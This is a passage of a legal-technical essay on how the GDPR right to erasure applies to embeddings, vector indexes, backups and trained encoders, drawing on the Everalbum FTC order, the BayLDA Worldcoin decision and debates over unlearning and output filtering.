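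Many organisations anonymise data instead of deleting it, often to keep it for statistics. This is lawful if the result is truly anonymous, but several authorities found organisations that had only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data. Large organisations sometimes used weaker methods than medium-sized ones. An operator that responds to an erasure request by deleting the user ID but keeping the embedding makes the same mistake as those that only replaced names.

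The authorities also found that some organisations treated closing an online account as erasure, even though the person's data stayed in their internal systems. Soft deletion in a vector database is similar.

### Guidance on AI models

Regulators have written much less about erasure from trained models than about erasure from databases. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of supervising AI products. Its observations on AI have separate sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on erasure. The right to object is still relevant to erasure, because a successful objection is one of the six grounds for it.

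Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, last updated in 2023, an organisation that deletes someone's data from its training set doesn't have to delete the models trained on it, unless the models contain that data or someone can infer it from them. The guidance notes that some models contain training data by design, such as classifiers that compare each new record with stored examples. The organisation may have to retrain or delete such models. A face gallery or a replay buffer would fall into this group, while an encoder would need closer examination.

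In its February 2025 recommendations, the French authority accepts that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a model. When the right does apply, the authority considers which solutions are reasonable for the developer and may allow more time.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB stated that when a model has been trained unlawfully, an authority can order the erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. This power belongs to the authorities, and it doesn't mean that every person whose data helped to train a model can demand the model's deletion.

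### Everalbum

The clearest order to delete both embeddings and models comes from the United States. In January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the Californian company Everalbum had deceived users of its photo storage app, Ever. According to the FTC, the company had told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, but had switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the EU, with no way to turn it off. It had also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but had kept them all until at least October 2019.

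The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to delete three kinds of material:

| Material | Whose data | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos | Users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings | Users who had not expressly consented to their creation | 90 days |
| Models and algorithms | Any Ever users whose biometric information helped to develop them | 90 days |

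The order defines a face embedding as data, "such as a numeric vector", derived wholly or partly from an image of a person's face. Read literally, this covers an average of several people's embeddings as well as a single one. The order also required the company to delete any model developed even partly with Ever users' biometric information, with no exception for users who had consented, no minimum amount of data, and no option to unlearn the data instead.

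The company had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law required it to keep, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to describe what it kept and why. The order didn't require an outside search of the company's storage or a test of its remaining models. The FTC made the order final in May 2021 without changes.

In 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had submitted all three sworn statements on time. It also said that the face-recognition technology it was selling had not been trained on data from Ever. It had closed the app in September 2020 and was training its products on public datasets, images of consenting employees and purchased images. The deletion may therefore have affected the company less than the wording of the order suggests.

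According to the JOLT Digest, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion of models an "important course correction". He contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms they had developed with the data. The FTC's 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already covered algorithms derived from Facebook users' data, although the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought the later order was the FTC's first to require the deletion of products made from improperly obtained data.

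The FTC's settlement with Everalbum binds only that company and is based on a ban on deceptive practices, not on a right to erasure. It shows what a regulator can obtain after a company has broken its promises, but it is weak evidence that an honest operator must delete a model because one person later asks for their data to be erased.

### Worldcoin

The most detailed European decision on stored biometric vectors concerns Worldcoin, a project now called World. The project scans people's eyes with a device called the Orb to check that each user is human and has registered only once. The Orb turns pictures of the irises into an iris code, a string of zeros and ones, and by default the project then deletes the pictures. When someone registers, the system compares the new code with every stored code and counts the positions at which they differ. A small number of differences means the person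 has registered before.

The Worldcoin Foundation, which ran the project, did not let users delete their codes. It argued that users who deleted their codes might register again, collect the project's cryptocurrency twice, or return to an online service that had banned them. It also argued that the codes weren't personal data, because they carried no names and nobody could reconstruct an iris from them.

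BayLDA (2025), Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector, rejected both arguments in a December 2024 decision. An iris code distinguishes one person from everyone else and the foundation used it for that purpose, so it was personal data whether or not anyone could reverse it. Before deleting a person's code, the system could check with the connected services whether that person was banned, and only a ban might justify keeping the code.

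In May 2024, during the investigation, the foundation replaced each stored code with two strings of random-looking numbers, called shares, and gave one to each of two companies. It said that it had thereby erased the codes. A simplified example shows why the system could still recognise people. Write the code as $c=(1,-1,1,1)$, with −1 in place of 0, and split it into

$$s_1=(5,\,2,\,-3,\,7),\qquad s_2=(-4,\,-3,\,4,\,-6),$$

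which add up to $c$. When someone with the code $q=(1,-1,1,-1)$ registers, one company computes $q\cdot s_1=-7$ and the other $q\cdot s_2=9$. The sum is 2, the same as $q\cdot c$, and the number of differing positions is $(4-2)/2=1$. The two companies can find the match without putting $c$ back together. The same split works for any embedding that a system compares by dot products.

BayLDA therefore treated the shares as personal data and the split as at most pseudonymisation. Both companies had to follow the foundation's instructions, and both stored their shares with the same cloud provider. BayLDA did not decide whether the result might differ if an independent organisation controlled one of the shares.

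The foundation had no legal basis for storing the codes or the shares after registration. Users had consented to the first comparison, but not to permanent storage for comparison with later users. Article 17 required the foundation to delete unlawfully processed data without waiting for a request. BayLDA also ruled out the exception for legal claims, which requires a specific proceeding, not just the possibility of one. On this reading, a clinic can't keep Alice's embedding in case she sues.

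BayLDA ordered the foundation to do the following:

- delete the codes and shares collected through its European business between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024, within one week;
- give users a way to have their data erased, within one month;
- obtain explicit consent for storing new codes or shares, within two months;
- stop storing and comparing them within one week, until it has met the previous two requirements.

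The foundation must also confirm in writing that it has deleted the data and explain how. If it ignored every order, it would owe penalty payments of €440,000, and BayLDA reserved the right to impose a separate fine.

The foundation objected that the deadlines were too short. BayLDA answered that Article 25 of the GDPR already requires operators to design systems that let them erase data without significant delay. An operator that hasn't done so can't use the resulting extra work as an excuse. This matters for continual learners, whose designers often choose a method without planning for deletion.

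The deadlines start only once the decision is final. BayLDA (2024) announced that the company intended to challenge it in court. No ruling on the challenge appears to have been published by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the orders have taken effect. The decision covers only codes and shares stored for comparison, and leaves other personal data for later proceedings. It doesn't settle what should happen to an algorithm developed with people's iris images.

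### Place by place

The table shows how these rules apply to an operator that has received a valid erasure request. The last column lists questions that no authority appears to have ruled on.

| Place | Clearly required | Disputed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding in a buffer or gallery | Erasure, if it is personal data | Whether it is personal without an ID | How close a match must be before the operator deletes a row |
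| Soft-deleted entry in an index | Actual removal | How soon the removal must follow | Whether the operator may wait for a rebuild that has no fixed date |
| Backup | A procedure that covers erasure requests | Whether waiting for the backup to expire is enough | The longest acceptable wait |
| Average or feature matrix | Correction or deletion, if it reveals something about the person | When a statistic becomes anonymous | Whether exact subtraction is always enough |
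| Encoder | Action, if someone can extract the person's data | Whether weights contain personal data | Which test of the remaining traces is sufficient |
| Other people's embeddings | Nothing, unless they reveal something about the person | Whether they can reveal enough to matter | Whether influence alone can ever create a duty |

Soft deletion can be a reasonable first step but not the final one, because the GDPR counts storage as processing. The EDPB suggests restricting the use of data while an organisation assesses a request, and hiding a vector from searches is one way to do that. But a database that rebuilds its index only after 20% of entries have been deleted may keep Alice's vector for years. An operator would struggle to call that erasure "without undue delay", especially if they could lower the threshold or start a rebuild themselves.

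Destroying an encryption key should count as erasure if no copy of the key or the unencrypted vector survives, because no one can then learn anything from the remaining bytes. This follows from the definition of personal data, but an operator that relies on it should be ready to prove that the key is gone. Splitting a vector and keeping both parts, as Worldcoin did, doesn't meet this condition.

To remove Alice's contribution from an average or matrix, the operator has to subtract it and delete earlier versions, since comparing versions could reveal it. Subtraction requires her embedding, which raises the question of whether an operator may store everyone's embeddings just to make later deletion possible. Article 25 of the GDPR favours designs that allow erasure, but the GDPR also requires operators to keep no more personal data than they need. Encrypting each embedding with its own key,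 or asking Alice to supply the record again, would satisfy both demands better than an archive of unencrypted embeddings.

The reason for the request matters most for the encoder. If the clinic used Alice's scan without a legal basis, an authority can order it to delete the encoder. If she consented and later changed her mind, the earlier training remains lawful under Article 7. The clinic must stop using her scan and delete the data it still holds, but whether it must also delete the encoder depends on whether the weights contain her data.

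### How far erasure must reach into a model

Lawyers and engineers disagree about what an operator must do when the weights do contain personal data. On the strictest view, it must clean the weights and statistics completely or retrain the model. Article 17 has no exception for cost or technical difficulty. Its second paragraph mentions cost only for the duty to inform others after an organisation has published the data, which suggests legislators left it out of the duty to erase on purpose. The operator also chose the design, and under BayLDA's reasoning, choosing one that makes erasure difficult does not count in its favour.

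Fairness is another reason to require an operator to delete the model. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* points out that a company that misused photos but keeps the resulting model also keeps the profit from its misconduct. Technical results also support deleting the model, since unlearned encoders often still recognise deleted classes and later training can strengthen what remains.

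The argument from fairness is convincing when the operator broke the law, but much weaker when a clinic trained its encoder with Alice's consent. Retraining may also require the clinic to keep every other patient's scan indefinitely, so a strict rule meant to protect Alice could leave more data about Bob in storage. If the rule requires removing every trace of influence, it also goes beyond the text of the GDPR, because Article 17 covers personal data, not everything that personal data has affected.

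Others argue that approximate unlearning is enough if the operator tests what remains. They reason that if nobody could learn anything about Alice from the adjusted weights by means reasonably likely to be used, the weights no longer contain her personal data and there is nothing left to erase, even if the model doesn't match the retrained reference. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 gives this view some support, because it mentions unlearning as a possible response when a model reproduces someone's data.

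This is the most convincing reading of the law, but it is hard to apply to one person because the available tests can barely detect a single record. If an attack can't find Alice's scan even in the original encoder, that may suggest the encoder never contained her data in the legal sense, but the clinic would need stronger evidence than one failed attack.

Tested unlearning is most useful when an attack could extract the data before unlearning and no longer can, as with a chatbot that used to complete a sentence with Alice's address. An operator with a formal guarantee, or with a classifier built from exact sums, is in a stronger position because it doesn't have to rely on failed attacks as evidence of deletion.

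The most lenient view is that filtering a model's output is enough to meet the duty to erase. A filter can stop a chatbot from producing Alice's address within hours, while retraining might take months and cost millions. EU law already accepts a similar remedy for search engines, which must sometimes remove a page from the results for a person's name even though the page stays online. On this view, a model that retains someone's data harms them only if it reveals the data to others.

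The comparison with search engines is imperfect. A page can stay online because its publisher has its own right to publish it, but an operator that keeps Alice's data in its weights usually has no such right. Users may get around the filter, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without it. The filter may also need a list of the people it protects, which would be a new set of personal data.

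The argument fails almost completely for embeddings. An encoder produces vectors instead of sentences, so there is no statement about Alice to block. In a vector database, an output filter is the same as soft deletion, and an intruder who reads the files can recover what it hides. A filter is still worth switching on as soon as Alice's request arrives, while the clinic removes her vector and corrects its sums.
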